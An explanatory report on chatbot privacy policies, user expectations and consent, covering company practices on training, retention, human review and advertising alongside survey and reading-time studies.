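# Privacy policies and user expectations in consumer AI products

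## What are these documents for, and what does "reasonable expectation" mean?

Consumer AI products are programs that members of the public use directly, most often chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. The company's computers produce the replies, and the company usually keeps a copy of each conversation. What it may do with that copy depends partly on law and partly on what it told the user beforehand. Disputes about chatbot privacy therefore involve both how companies describe their practices and what users expect.

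### Three kinds of disclosure

The terms of service are the contract that a company says governs use of its product. The company's lawyers write them, and much of the content is unrelated to data, such as who may hold an account, which uses the company forbids, how far it limits its liability, and where a user must bring a dispute. The terms are meant to bind users legally, and if a user later sues, the company will offer them as evidence of an agreement. Most people see them once, as a link near the button that creates the account.

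A privacy policy is a company's public statement of what personal data it collects, uses, keeps and shares. Lawyers write it, but legislatures and regulators dictate much of its content. California matters most because the large American chatbot companies all serve Californians and must follow the state's rules. Under a provision in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), a commercial website or online service that collects personal information from California residents must post its privacy policy conspicuously. A companion provision, Public.Law's *CA Bus & Prof Code Section 22576* (2023), makes it unlawful for a company to break its own posted policy, whether knowingly and willfully or negligently and materially. The state can therefore enforce the policy even if no user reads it.

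California's privacy agency, the CPPA (2026), prescribes the contents of a privacy policy in some detail in its current regulations. A business must list the categories of personal information it collected in the past twelve months, where it got them, why it collected them, and which kinds of company received them. It must also date the policy and link to it from its homepage or its app's download page, using the word "privacy" in the link. Other places have different rules, so policies vary by region. For example, OpenAI has a *US privacy policy* (2026) dated September 10 and a separate *Europe privacy policy* (2026) dated August 24.

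In-product explanation covers any information about data that users get within the product, including sign-up text, pop-ups, labels on settings, banners, help pages, and the chatbot's answers to questions about what happens to their chats. Designers and support staff write most of this, but nobody writes the chatbot's answers in advance, so they are the least dependable. Users see these explanations while using the product, often as they decide what to type. The explanations can satisfy a legal duty to give notice when the company collects data, and they can also become evidence of what the company led people to expect.

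In practice, the boundaries between these documents are unclear. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, found that the main privacy policies of six American developers were not specific enough to their chatbots. The researchers had to follow links to sub-policies, then open a new account with each chatbot and collect the documents linked from the sign-up process, chat screen and settings. Some of the governing texts were lists of frequently asked questions. Google (2026) combines legal notice with practical advice on its support site, where it tells Gemini users that human reviewers see some of the data it collects and asks them not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see.

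### Notice and consent

These texts follow the notice and consent approach, in which a company discloses its practices and treats the user's click or continued use as acceptance. The approach grew out of the fair information practice principles, which an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare proposed in 1973 in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a report on computerised record keeping. The committee wanted no secret record systems, and it wanted record keepers to ensure that data were reliable and guard against misuse. People should be able to learn what a record held and how the organisation used it, correct errors, and stop information obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. The committee saw nothing inherently unfair in trading some privacy for a benefit, but held that "both parties to the exchange should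 participate in setting the terms," which users don't do when they accept whole a policy that the company drafted.

The committee's work influenced the Privacy Act of 1974, which binds federal agencies. In 1980 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, issued guidelines that *Data Protection Principles for the 21st Century* (2022) describes as the foundation for most national data protection laws. Under those guidelines, an organisation should specify its purposes by the time it collects the data (OECD, 2013). It may then use the data for those purposes, or for new ones that are not incompatible with them, if it specifies each change of purpose. Any other use needs the person's consent or the authority of law. American regulators took a narrower approach to private business. In a 1998 report the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, set out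 the *Fair Information Practice Principles*. It treated notice as the most fundamental, followed by choice about secondary uses, meaning those beyond what the transaction needs. Websites then posted notices. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) records that 14% of sites in the agency's 1998 sample disclosed anything about their practices, against 88% of a sample of busy sites two years later. But of the sites in the later sample that collected identifying information, only 20% at least partly offered all four of notice, choice, access and security. The commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a law. Congress had still not passed a general consumer privacy law when King and colleagues wrote in 2025.

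European law kept the duty to disclose and added conditions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that collects data from people must tell them at the time its purposes, its legal basis and who will receive the data. The UK's copy of the text has this requirement under the heading *Information to be provided where personal data are collected*. The European Commission's *What information must be given to individuals whose data is collected?* explains that the language must be clear and plain. The company also needs a legal basis for what it does, such as contract, consent or legitimate interests, so disclosure alone does not make a practice lawful.

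According to Helen Nissenbaum's *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), notice and consent has lasted because it looks like control over one's own information, which is how many people define privacy, and because it suits a free market, where personal information is part of the price and informed buyers decide whether the price is right. Companies can fairly add that it lets people with different tastes choose differently. Nissenbaum argues that no amount of redrafting will fix notice and consent, because of what she calls the transparency paradox. A notice that details every flow of data is too long and technical to understand, while a short one leaves out particulars that might change a reader's mind.

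She considers the objection that patients sign consent forms for surgery without grasping the details, yet few people call that system broken. She answers that the forms work because medical training, licensing, professional codes and peer oversight also protect patients, whereas online users have only the form. Even so, she allows that notice and consent may be the best approach available until comparable assurances develop.

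### What "expectation" can mean

People use "expectation" in three senses, and arguments about chatbots often shift between them. An expectation can be a prediction about what will happen to a message, a norm about what ought to happen to it, or a legal standard, meaning what a court or regulator treats as reasonable whether or not the user had any view. These can easily differ. For example, someone who assumes that every app sells their data may predict a sale correctly and still think it wrong.

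Surveys can measure either of the first two, so the wording of a question matters a lot. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured both separately in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. They asked ChatGPT users whether their conversations would remain private, and then whether particular uses of those conversations were appropriate in a series of invented scenarios. A company that disclosed a practice has a good answer to a user who complains of being surprised by it, provided the user saw the disclosure. It has a much weaker answer to someone who knew about the practice and objected anyway.

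The legal sense itself varies from one body of law to another. Under the Fourth Amendment, which restrains government searches, American courts ask whether a person expected privacy and whether society regards that expectation as reasonable. California's consumer rules pose a different question, about purposes. Under the CPPA regulations, a business's purposes for collecting personal information must be consistent with consumers' reasonable expectations, and those depend on five factors:

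- the relationship between the consumer and the business;
- the type, nature and amount of information;
- where the information comes from and how the business collects it;
- how specific, explicit, prominent and clear the disclosures are;
- how apparent it is to the consumer that other companies are involved.

Disclosure is one of the five factors. The agency gives the example of a flashlight app, whose users would not expect it to collect their location to provide light.

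A business may also use data for a further disclosed purpose if that purpose is compatible with the context of collection. The agency treats repairing faults in the service a person asked for as strongly linked to what they expected, and using cloud storage data to develop an unrelated facial recognition product as weakly linked. Training a chatbot on its users' conversations falls somewhere between those examples. The business needs consent for anything outside these limits, and accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent.

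### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity is the best-known attempt to make the second sense of expectation, what ought to happen, precise. Nissenbaum set it out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* in 2004 and restated it in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* in 2019. In this theory, privacy means that information flows appropriately, not that it stays secret. A flow is appropriate when it fits the legitimate norms of the setting in which someone gave the information. For example, a patient loses no privacy by telling a doctor about a symptom.

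An analyst describes an information flow using five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information moves. *Position* (2025) gives the example of a patient sending their own medical data to a doctor for a check-up. Possible transmission principles include consent, "in confidence", "required by law" and "sold". The actors must be identified by role, such as doctor, employer or friend, and *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) argues that a norm is incomplete unless all five values are specified. If the doctor sells the record to a marketing company, the information and its subject stay the same, but the recipient is new and the transmission principle changes from confidence to sale. The theory attributes the shock patients would feel to these changes.

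When a practice breaches an established norm, Nissenbaum presumes in favour of the norm, then weighs the interests of everyone affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality, for example, serves the purposes of medicine, because patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which can harm other people's health as well as their own. One objection to this presumption is that established practices may merely be the ones that suited the powerful. She accepts this possibility and hopes the evaluation will expose such cases.

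Contextual integrity is hard to apply to chatbots for two reasons. First, its five parameters don't include how data is used. When a company trains a model on chats it already holds, the data may not reach any new recipient, so the five parameters can miss what has changed. Helen Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta urged her to add use as a sixth parameter, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. Second, people use the same chatbot in many settings. They might bring it medical questions, legal questions and recipes in the same afternoon, and the norms for each differ.

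### One message, followed through

Marta, an invented user, packs orders in a warehouse. She tells a chatbot that her left hand has trembled for a month and that she has told nobody. She names her supervisor, who has disciplined her for slow work, and asks whether she should mention the tremor at Thursday's meeting.

Marta is the sender. The information is about a symptom and a workplace dispute, and its subjects are Marta and the supervisor. The recipient and the transmission principle are harder to identify. If she had asked a nurse, the recipient would be a health professional and the principle would be confidentiality. An employment lawyer would have a similar duty. The chatbot company has neither role, and it says it received the message under the terms of its privacy policy.

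The company first stores the message. In a March 2025 notice, Google (2025) told adult Gemini users that it kept their activity for up to 18 months by default, which they could change to 3 or 36. A memory feature may then save the tremor and the dispute as facts about Marta and bring them into later conversations. Someone may also read the message. In the same notice, Google described reviewers, including people from outside companies, who read and annotate conversations after Google has disconnected them from the user's account. Disconnecting the account would not remove a supervisor's name from the text. The company may also train models on the exchange, unless it offers a training opt-out and Marta has found and used it.

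Advertising is a newer possibility, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026), the policy dated April 30 lets the company receive purchase data from advertisers and share user information with outside marketing partners. Finally, if Marta sues her employer, the employer's lawyers may ask for her chats about the dispute, and a judge may order her or the AI company to hand them over.

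Suppose Marta predicts that a machine will answer and that the chat will stay in her history until she deletes it. She also thinks the company ought to treat the chat much as a nurse would. The table compares each possibility with those beliefs. The last column compares it with the California standard or, for the court order, with the rules on evidence.

| What happens | Gap from her prediction | Gap from what she thinks proper | Gap from the legal standard |
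|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Small, unless a copy outlasts deletion | Small while she still uses the chat | None if the service needs the copy; arguable after that |
| Memory | Large if the tremor surfaces in an unrelated chat | Depends on the occasion | Small within the same product, wider if another product draws on it |
| Human review | Large; she pictured only a machine | Large; a stranger reads what she would tell a nurse | Turns on how apparent the company made the reviewers' involvement |
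| Training | Large if she never noticed the setting | Moderate; she might accept a better service but not reuse of her symptoms | Unsettled; turns on the link between answering her and building later models |
| Advertising | Large | Large; her symptom helps to sell something | Probably large without separate consent |
| Court order | Large; she did not think of the chat as evidence | Small for the relevant messages, large for her whole history | Small; the argument is mostly about how much the other side may see |

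The company would reply that it disclosed all of this, and perhaps that it warned her against entering anything confidential. The warning is honest, and users who read it will have more accurate expectations. But it is hard to comply with, because Marta cannot get useful advice about the meeting without mentioning the tremor.

Notice and consent does not protect the supervisor. Marta typed his name, but he has never opened an account or received a notice, and only Marta clicked to agree. An analyst using contextual integrity would at least have to list him as a subject and ask how the flow of information affects him.

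## What do AI companies' policies say they do with conversations, and what do they leave out?

What a company does with a message like Marta's depends first on the rights it has reserved. King and colleagues at Stanford University compared those rights at Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and by some estimates they together hold nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The researchers analysed 28 documents: each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and the related sub-policies and help pages.

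The researchers coded the documents by hand, tagging each passage with the practice it described. Most of the tags came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, the statute behind the California regulations described above, and covered matters such as what a company collects, how long it keeps the data and who else receives it. Some came from the GDPR. Neither law has a category for chats as training data, so the researchers added their own. A second researcher checked each person's coding. The method records what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Where a practice is marked "not specified", the company may not do it, or may do it without telling anyone.

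### Six companies in May 2025

King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appeared to train models on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention training. The researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot saying that Amazon might review and keep users' conversations to develop its services, "including AI models", but their summary table marks Amazon "not specified". They are also inconsistent about Google, reporting no clear way to opt out of training in the text but listing one in the table.

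Anthropic joined the other five only after the researchers had collected their documents. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* ruled out training on a conversation unless the user had opted in, reported the chat to the company, or written something that its safety systems flagged. In August 2025 the company announced that it would train on chats unless the user opted out, and it kept the exceptions for flagged and reported chats. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the switch for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms. The change took effect on October 8, 2025, after a short postponement noted in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

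King and colleagues found that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Meta said only that it kept information for as long as it needed it to provide its products, meet legal obligations or protect its own or others' interests. Amazon, Google and OpenAI said they might also train on files that users uploaded with a prompt. Microsoft excluded the contents of files, but it trained on data from its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and people's interactions with its ads. Meta trained on posts, photos and captions from its social networks, but not on private messages.

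The companies' policies on minors differed. Anthropic accepted no users under 18, though it did not verify ages. Microsoft let teenagers use Copilot but did not train on the chats of signed-in users under 18. Google trained on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did not describe any separate treatment for teenagers, and King and colleagues infer that they probably trained on teenagers' chats by default. The paper's headline claim that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats therefore seems to combine Google's opt-in scheme with the inferences about Amazon, Meta and OpenAI.

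Sensitive information is a larger problem in chats than in most other records because people explain their circumstances. The researchers contrast knowing that someone has HIV with knowing that they caught it by injecting drugs. Only Microsoft said it removed specific details, such as names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data, from chats before training on them. Other companies may have done the same without mentioning it, but users could not tell from their policies.

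None of the six companies explained how it stored chat histories and memories, or when it separated them from users' identities. Nor did any explain whether it used the chatbot's saved memories and intermediate reasoning for training along with the messages. The companies' disclosures were scattered across documents, and the researchers had to code six for OpenAI alone. They add that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to sub-policies, which often contain the details about AI.

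### Where the companies stand in 2026

Parts of that account are now out of date. OpenAI shows ads to people on its Free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan, and its US policy of May 18, 2026 lets it personalise those ads, subject to the user's settings. A September 10 revision adds these users' ads history and interests to the data OpenAI collects, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI privacy policy*, a machine-written summary on a site that archives companies' terms. OpenAI still keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, but it now commits to removing deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions. The May policy's section on children covers age limits, parental permission and linked parent accounts but does not mention training, so it is unclear from that section whether OpenAI trains on teenagers' chats.

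Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) now makes clear that users can stop the company from training on their future chats by turning off a setting called Keep Activity. Google then keeps those chats for 72 hours. Users can also turn off automatic deletion of their activity, an option that Google's 2025 notice did not offer. The anoni.net community's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), based on Google's help pages as of November 8, reports that Keep Activity is still on by default for adults with personal accounts.

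Anthropic now says it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, but its August 2025 announcement, *Updates to our consumer terms*, does not list the kinds of data as Microsoft did. King and colleagues had found no clear way to opt out for Meta AI, but James's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (2026) now offers advice on opting out, both for Meta AI and for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Digital Matters' *Does AI Train on Your Data?* (2026) covers the training settings in Copilot.

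The table compares six consumer products. The rows for Meta AI and Copilot depend mostly on documents from May 2025. A dash means unknown, not "no".

| Product | Source and date | Training | After the user deletes a chat | Human review | Advertising | Feedback and safety flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI, May 2026; King and colleagues, May 2025 | On by default; opt-out available | Removal within 30 days, except content already de-identified for training and safety or legal cases | Yes, for training | Personalised ads on Free and Go | Banned content may stay longer; no period given |
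| Claude | Anthropic, July 2026 | On by default; opt-out available | Removal within 30 days; de-identified training copies may last up to 5 years | Safety review of flagged chats | None | Both may train models despite an opt-out; feedback stays 5 years, flagged chats up to 2 |
| Gemini | Google, May 2026 | On by default for adults; opt-out covers future chats | Chats that reviewers have read stay up to 3 years | A subset of chats; reviewers include contractors | Google does not use chats for ads | Feedback brings in the last 24 hours of chats, for up to 3 years; safety review continues after opt-out |
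| Meta AI | King and colleagues, May 2025; James, September 2026 | On by default; opt-out advice available | No period given | Contractors told reporters they read chats | — | — |
| Copilot | King and colleagues, May 2025; Digital Matters, November 2026 | On by default; opt-out available | — | — | — | — |
| Grok | James, September 2026 | On by default; opt-out advice available | — | — | — | — |

An opt-out may not stay in force. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their chats used for training by turning off a switch in their settings or sending a request through OpenAI's privacy portal, and the company says either is enough. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on a blog critical of AI, describes a September discussion on the forum Hacker News in which users reported finding the switch back on after an app update or a change of plan. Several users in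 the EU said theirs had stayed off. These reports are anecdotal, and OpenAI says it respects opt-outs.

Businesses get different terms. OpenAI does not train on an organisation's data unless the organisation opts in, and Anthropic's consumer policy changes do not apply to its Team and Enterprise plans. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, in which paying customers have privacy by default and consumers must ask for it. But paying alone does not bring this protection, which comes with a business contract. Anthropic's training setting applies to Pro and Max subscribers as well as free users, and Google's help pages do not distinguish between free and paid plans. The protection also mostly concerns training. Anthropic keeps flagged chats from its commercial products for up to two years, as it does for consumers.

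### A chat, an opt-out and a deletion

Suppose Marta sent her message about the tremor to Claude with the model training setting on. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes what each later step would do.

On day 0, Anthropic stores the chat in her history. Because the training setting is on, it may also keep a de-identified copy in its training pipeline for up to five years.

On day 10, Marta turns the setting off. Anthropic says it will then not use her previous or new chats for future training, including the message about her tremor. The opt-out does not affect models already trained on the chat or training runs already under way, so if a run that included her message began on day 5, it continues. Anthropic does not state on the page whether it then deletes the de-identified copy or keeps it unused.

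**Day 20.** She deletes the chat. It disappears from her history immediately, and Anthropic says it will delete it from its back-end storage within 30 days, by day 50. Deletion doesn't change how the chat can be used for training, because she had already opted out and Anthropic had promised not to use it again. If she had left the setting on, deletion would have excluded the chat from future training. Here, it mainly removes the readable copy that anyone who broke into the system could have found.

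Two events on day 0 would have changed this. If Anthropic's automated systems had flagged the chat as a violation of its usage policy, the company could have kept the text for up to two years and the chat's safety scores for up to seven. It could also have used the chat to improve models despite the opt-out, according to the July 2026 policy text archived by ConductAtlas. A question about a tremor is unlikely to trigger a flag, but Marta could easily have clicked the thumbs-down button under an unhelpful answer. Anthropic might then have stored the whole conversation as feedback, which it keeps for five years. Deleting the chat on day 20 might not have removed that copy.

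The same three steps have different results on ChatGPT and Gemini, even though all three products have an off switch and a delete button. On ChatGPT, the 30-day promise does not cover content that OpenAI de-identified and separated from the account while the user allowed training. If that happened before day 10, neither opting out nor deleting the chat would undo it. On Gemini, turning off Keep Activity on day 10 protects only future chats, so Marta would have to delete the old one herself. If a reviewer had read it by then, Google would keep it for up to three years, disconnected from her account.

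### How the documents have grown

In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 74 versions of privacy policies, collected from a web archive, and 115 supplementary documents from 11 developers in five countries. The earliest policy is OpenAI's from February 2021, and the collection ends in August 2025. For Google and Meta, the researchers used only AI-specific documents because the main policies cover each company's whole business. The sample does not include Microsoft or Amazon.

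The policies averaged 3,346 words, about 54% more than the 2,178-word average for general software in 2019. xAI's were the longest, averaging 5,646. The comparison probably overstates how unusual the length of chatbot policies is, because it sets recent documents against older ones and the paper also cites a similar average, 3,200 words, for popular software in 2018. It is clearer that chatbot policies are harder to read. Their median reading level, a US school grade that a standard formula calculates from word and sentence length, rose from 14.8 in 2023 to 15.7 in 2025, compared with 13.2 for general software in 2019. A score near 16 corresponds to the end of a university degree.

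The policies also remained vague. Tao and colleagues found that the share of sentences containing at least one word from a fixed list of hedging terms fell from 81% in 2023 to 75% in 2025, compared with 72% for general software in 2021. The policies are long and difficult to read yet still leave much out, although Nissenbaum's transparency paradox describes a trade-off between detail and readability. Of the latest main policies the researchers coded, only Mistral's tied retention periods to particular types of information.

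The researchers matched the sentences in each version with those in the previous one and sorted the unmatched ones into additions, deletions and modifications. They found 3,463 edits, most of them additions. Two researchers assigned each edit to a topic and agreed about 93% of the time. Most edits concerned what the company itself collects, and many others concerned particular regions or groups of users.

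Tao and colleagues then compared the dates of the edits with 18 events. Product launches tended to coincide with new wording. When Mistral released its products in December 2023, for example, it replaced a statement that it collected no private or customer data with a description of what it collected. Policies took longer to change after regulators acted. OpenAI added explanations of its legal basis and of model training about a month after Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. xAI added a section on Europe nearly three months after the Irish regulator went to court over the use of X users' posts and other data to train Grok. The researchers don't treat the timing as proof that the events caused the edits, but the Italian case is fairly persuasive because OpenAI's additions addressed the regulator's complaints. By contrast, a 2023 US executive order on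 AI had no visible effect on American companies' policies.

### Wording that leaves practice open

Three expressions recur in the policies, and each makes it harder to tell what has happened to a particular chat.

When a policy says a company "may" do something, readers can't tell whether the company does it. OpenAI's statement that it "may use" content to train models is true whether it trains on every eligible chat, a small sample or none. King and colleagues assume that a company does what it says it may do unless it states otherwise. This assumption is safer for users, although it will sometimes be wrong. Companies sometimes add or remove "may" when they revise a policy. OpenAI removed it from a sentence about aggregating data in its European policy, which turned an option into a commitment, and later put it back. In July 2026 Anthropic changed a sentence about feedback from "we will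 store the entire related conversation" to "we may store" it.

The phrase "improve our services" is broad enough to cover fixing a bug, studying how people use the product or training a new model. OpenAI gives training as one example of improvement. Google lists maintaining, improving and developing services as separate purposes, then extends all of them to its generative AI models. Such broad wording weakens purpose limitation, the rule against using data in ways incompatible with the purpose of collection, because few uses of a chat are incompatible with improving the service. The wording can also affect how much an opt-out covers. Before July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it might use chats to train its models and improve its services unless the user opted out. It now refers to training and improving its AI models. The new wording is clearer about what the setting controls, but it can also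 be read as leaving other kinds of service improvement outside the opt-out.

"De-identified" means that the company has removed details that link data to a person, but someone might still work out who the person is. A colleague who read Marta's message could recognise her even if OpenAI had removed her name and account number. OpenAI promises not to re-identify such data unless the law requires it. Tao and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both added wording that allowed re-identification in some circumstances. Google uses "disconnected" for chats that outside reviewers read and "anonymized" for data it creates from chats to improve its services. The Gemini activity settings do not control whether Google creates anonymized data. Users therefore have the least control over data that companies describe as no longer theirs, and they must trust the companies' judgement about that.

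### The companies' reasons

Companies justify training on chats mainly by its benefits to users. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone" and tells users that their content makes ChatGPT better for them and for others. Microsoft argues that more varied conversations help Copilot handle regional languages, cultural references and current topics. Google says its reviewers look for poor, inaccurate or harmful answers and suggest better ones, which later models learn from. Anthropic says it makes an exception for flagged chats to detect harmful content, enforce its policies and advance safety research. Letting people who break the rules opt out would weaken that work.

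These benefits are plausible and help explain the default. Most people leave settings alone, so a company that asked for permission first would probably receive fewer chats, from a less varied group of users. King and colleagues object that the companies present a shared benefit without stating the risks, and that the wording of OpenAI's switch plays on users' guilt. They recommend that policymakers require an opt-in. Google already has one for some data. By default, it uses typed chats to improve its services, but not voice recordings or the video and screens that people share with Gemini. Google evidently finds it practical to ask permission for recordings, so the case against asking for text has to depend on text being more useful or less sensitive.

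Companies are less explicit about why they use broad wording, and Tao and colleagues mostly infer the reasons. A model's behaviour is hard to predict, so an exact statement about what it might reproduce could turn out to be false. Laws differ between countries, and general wording lets one policy serve in many of them. OpenAI renamed a section on California privacy rights "Additional U.S. State Disclosures" and replaced references to the California statute with "local law". Products also change quickly, so a specific promise can become untrue at the next release. Companies also borrow wording from one another. xAI and Alibaba seem to have adapted Anthropic's clause on feedback, which may have saved them some drafting but may not describe their own products well.

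King and colleagues suspect that companies also want to describe data use so generally that the notice covers almost anything they might later build. The documents cannot show which motive prevailed. But some of the missing facts would stay true across countries and product releases. For example, Google could publish the proportion of chats its reviewers read, and Anthropic could state whether opting out deletes the copy it keeps for five years.

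## Do users read the documents, and what do they believe happens to their data?

Few people read privacy policies or terms of service. Most of the evidence predates chatbots and comes from studies of websites and social networks. The findings probably apply to chatbots too, because chatbot companies use the same kinds of document and similar sign-up screens. Research on chatbot users is more recent and is mainly about what they believe happens to their conversations.

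### How long reading would take

McDonald and Cranor's *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) estimated how long an American would need to read the policy of every website they visited in a year. It used 2,514 words as the typical length, based on the policies of 75 popular sites. At 250 words a minute, a normal speed for someone with a high school education, one policy takes about 10 minutes to read.

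The number of sites was harder to estimate. Using figures from the audience measurement company Nielsen, they put the average user at 59 sites a month at work and 112 at home. Multiplying by 12 would have counted favourite sites over and over, so they cut the yearly total by 34% for work and 26% for home, which left 1,462 sites. The last step is:

10 minutes × 1,462 sites = 14,620 minutes, or about 244 hours a year.

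McDonald and Cranor calculated that an American internet user would need 40 minutes a day to read the privacy policies of the websites they visit. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours a year, which does not match this calculation.) They valued that time at $781 billion a year nationwide, when the entire American online advertising market was worth about $21 billion.

The number of sites is the weakest input to McDonald and Cranor's estimate. They calculated how much people's weekly visits overlapped within a month, then assumed the same overlap from month to month across a year. People tend to revisit the same sites, so the real overlap is probably greater and the number of sites smaller. But half as many sites would still mean about 120 hours of reading a year, far more than anyone is likely to do.

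The table repeats the first step for chatbot companies. Each length is the average Tao and colleagues calculated across archived versions of that company's policy.

| Policy | Average words | Minutes at 250 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Popular websites, 2008 | 2,514 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 2,797 | 11 |
| All chatbot companies measured | 3,346 | 13 |
| Anthropic | 3,768 | 15 |
| xAI | 5,646 | 23 |

The 2008 calculation put the time needed to read the policies of 1,462 sites at 244 hours a year. That total would rise to about 326 hours if every policy were as long as the average chatbot's, but people use far fewer chatbots than that. OpenAI's policy takes eleven minutes to read, which is little time for someone who opens ChatGPT every day, so lack of time can't be the only reason people skip it.

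Those 11 minutes are a minimum, because they leave out the sub-policies and help pages and assume a high school graduate's reading speed for text written at the level of a university degree. Tao and colleagues also found 22 versions of OpenAI's policy between February 2021 and June 2025, and reading all of them in full would have taken about four hours. McDonald and Cranor gave people one of six policies and asked five questions about it, such as whether the company could put them on a marketing list. For the policies of about 2,500 words, the median time to answer was 23 to 24 minutes, more than twice as long as reading the whole text.

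### Who reads at sign-up

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, according to Jeff Sovern's post about the study on a consumer law blog. A "quick join" option let them accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% took it. Those who did open the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it should have taken about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them, though they should have taken about 16 minutes to read.

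The researchers planted absurd clauses in the terms. One said NameDrop would share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers. Another required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Nearly all participants (98%) missed these clauses, and 93% accepted the terms. The few who declined spent about 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who accepted.

Older people behaved much like the students, who might have been unusually careless because they were signing up for an unknown service as part of a class. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's *Older Adults and 'The Biggest Lie on the Internet'* (2022) repeated the exercise with 500 people aged 50 or over, and 83% accepted terms that obliged them to give up a kidney or an eyeball.

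The experiments are good evidence that people don't read the terms, but weaker evidence that this harms them. No court would enforce a term that claims someone's child, and people may sensibly assume that a service's terms are roughly like everyone else's. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* gives that assumption some support. In its field experiment, Facebook users judged many of the site's terms correctly without having read them, and were too optimistic about only a few unfavourable ones. If chatbot users are similar, the practices they would fail to guess matter most, and the details of retention periods and training opt-outs are good candidates.

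### What people think a privacy policy promises

Many people misunderstand the term "privacy policy". In *Persistent Misperceptions*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2018) collected six American surveys from 2003 to 2015 that tested what people took it to mean. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School conducted five of them and the Pew Research Center conducted one. In every survey, a majority of respondents accepted a false statement, usually that a site with a privacy policy will not share a visitor's information.

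The Annenberg team asked again in 2022. *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) reports that 33% of 2,014 American adults thought the statement true, 44% correctly called it false and 23% did not know. Its headline figure of 56% combines those who were wrong with those who did not know. The earlier surveys left out people who were unsure, so the last row of the table does the same to make the years comparable.

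| Year | False statement | Share of those with an answer who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | The site will not share my information | 59% |
| 2005 | The site will not share my information | 71% |
| 2009 | The site cannot share it without my permission | 73% |
| 2012 | The site cannot share it without my permission | 65% |
| 2014 (Pew) | The company keeps everything it collects confidential | 54% |
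| 2015 | The site will not share it without my permission | 63% |
| 2022 | The site will not share it without my permission | 43% |

By this measure, the mistaken belief that having a privacy policy limits data sharing has become much less common. Part of the fall may come from the method, since the earlier Annenberg surveys were telephone interviews and most people answered the 2022 survey online, where "don't know" is easier to choose. A third of all respondents still held the belief in 2022. Joseph Turow, who led the Annenberg surveys, told the Pew Research Center that many people "simply look at the label" and take it to mean that their privacy is protected. People who believe this have little reason to open the policy.

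People also overestimate some kinds of data collection. In the 2022 survey, 44% believed that some social media platforms secretly listen to conversations through users' phones to sell them ads, and only 16% correctly said this was false. People can therefore be suspicious of companies in general and still have misplaced trust in a particular document.

Turow and colleagues also scored respondents out of 17 on statements like these, and 77% failed. That figure is an imperfect measure of privacy knowledge because several of the statements had little to do with privacy, including one on whether travel sites must list the cheapest air fare, and the researchers counted "don't know" as wrong.

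### Whether clearer wording changes what people think they agreed to

Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016), in *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, tested whether the clarity of a privacy policy changes what readers think they have accepted. They used large samples weighted to match the census and real excerpts from policies at issue in class actions against Facebook, Google and Yahoo. In one experiment, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, 1,441 users of social media and email read about Facebook's facial recognition and Google's automated analysis of emails. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to older, vaguer excerpts, some of which courts had found insufficient to notify users, and others to newer excerpts that described the practice explicitly.

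The policy's wording made no measurable difference. Readers of both versions generally said that accepting the policy allowed the company's practices, though they also considered those practices intrusive. Many had read the excerpts closely, so inattention doesn't explain the result. Lior Strahilevitz, a law professor at Chicago, suggested that lawyers concentrate on the language while other readers draw on past experience and beliefs. Someone who is used to invasive practices may assume that the law permits them, regardless of the policy's wording.

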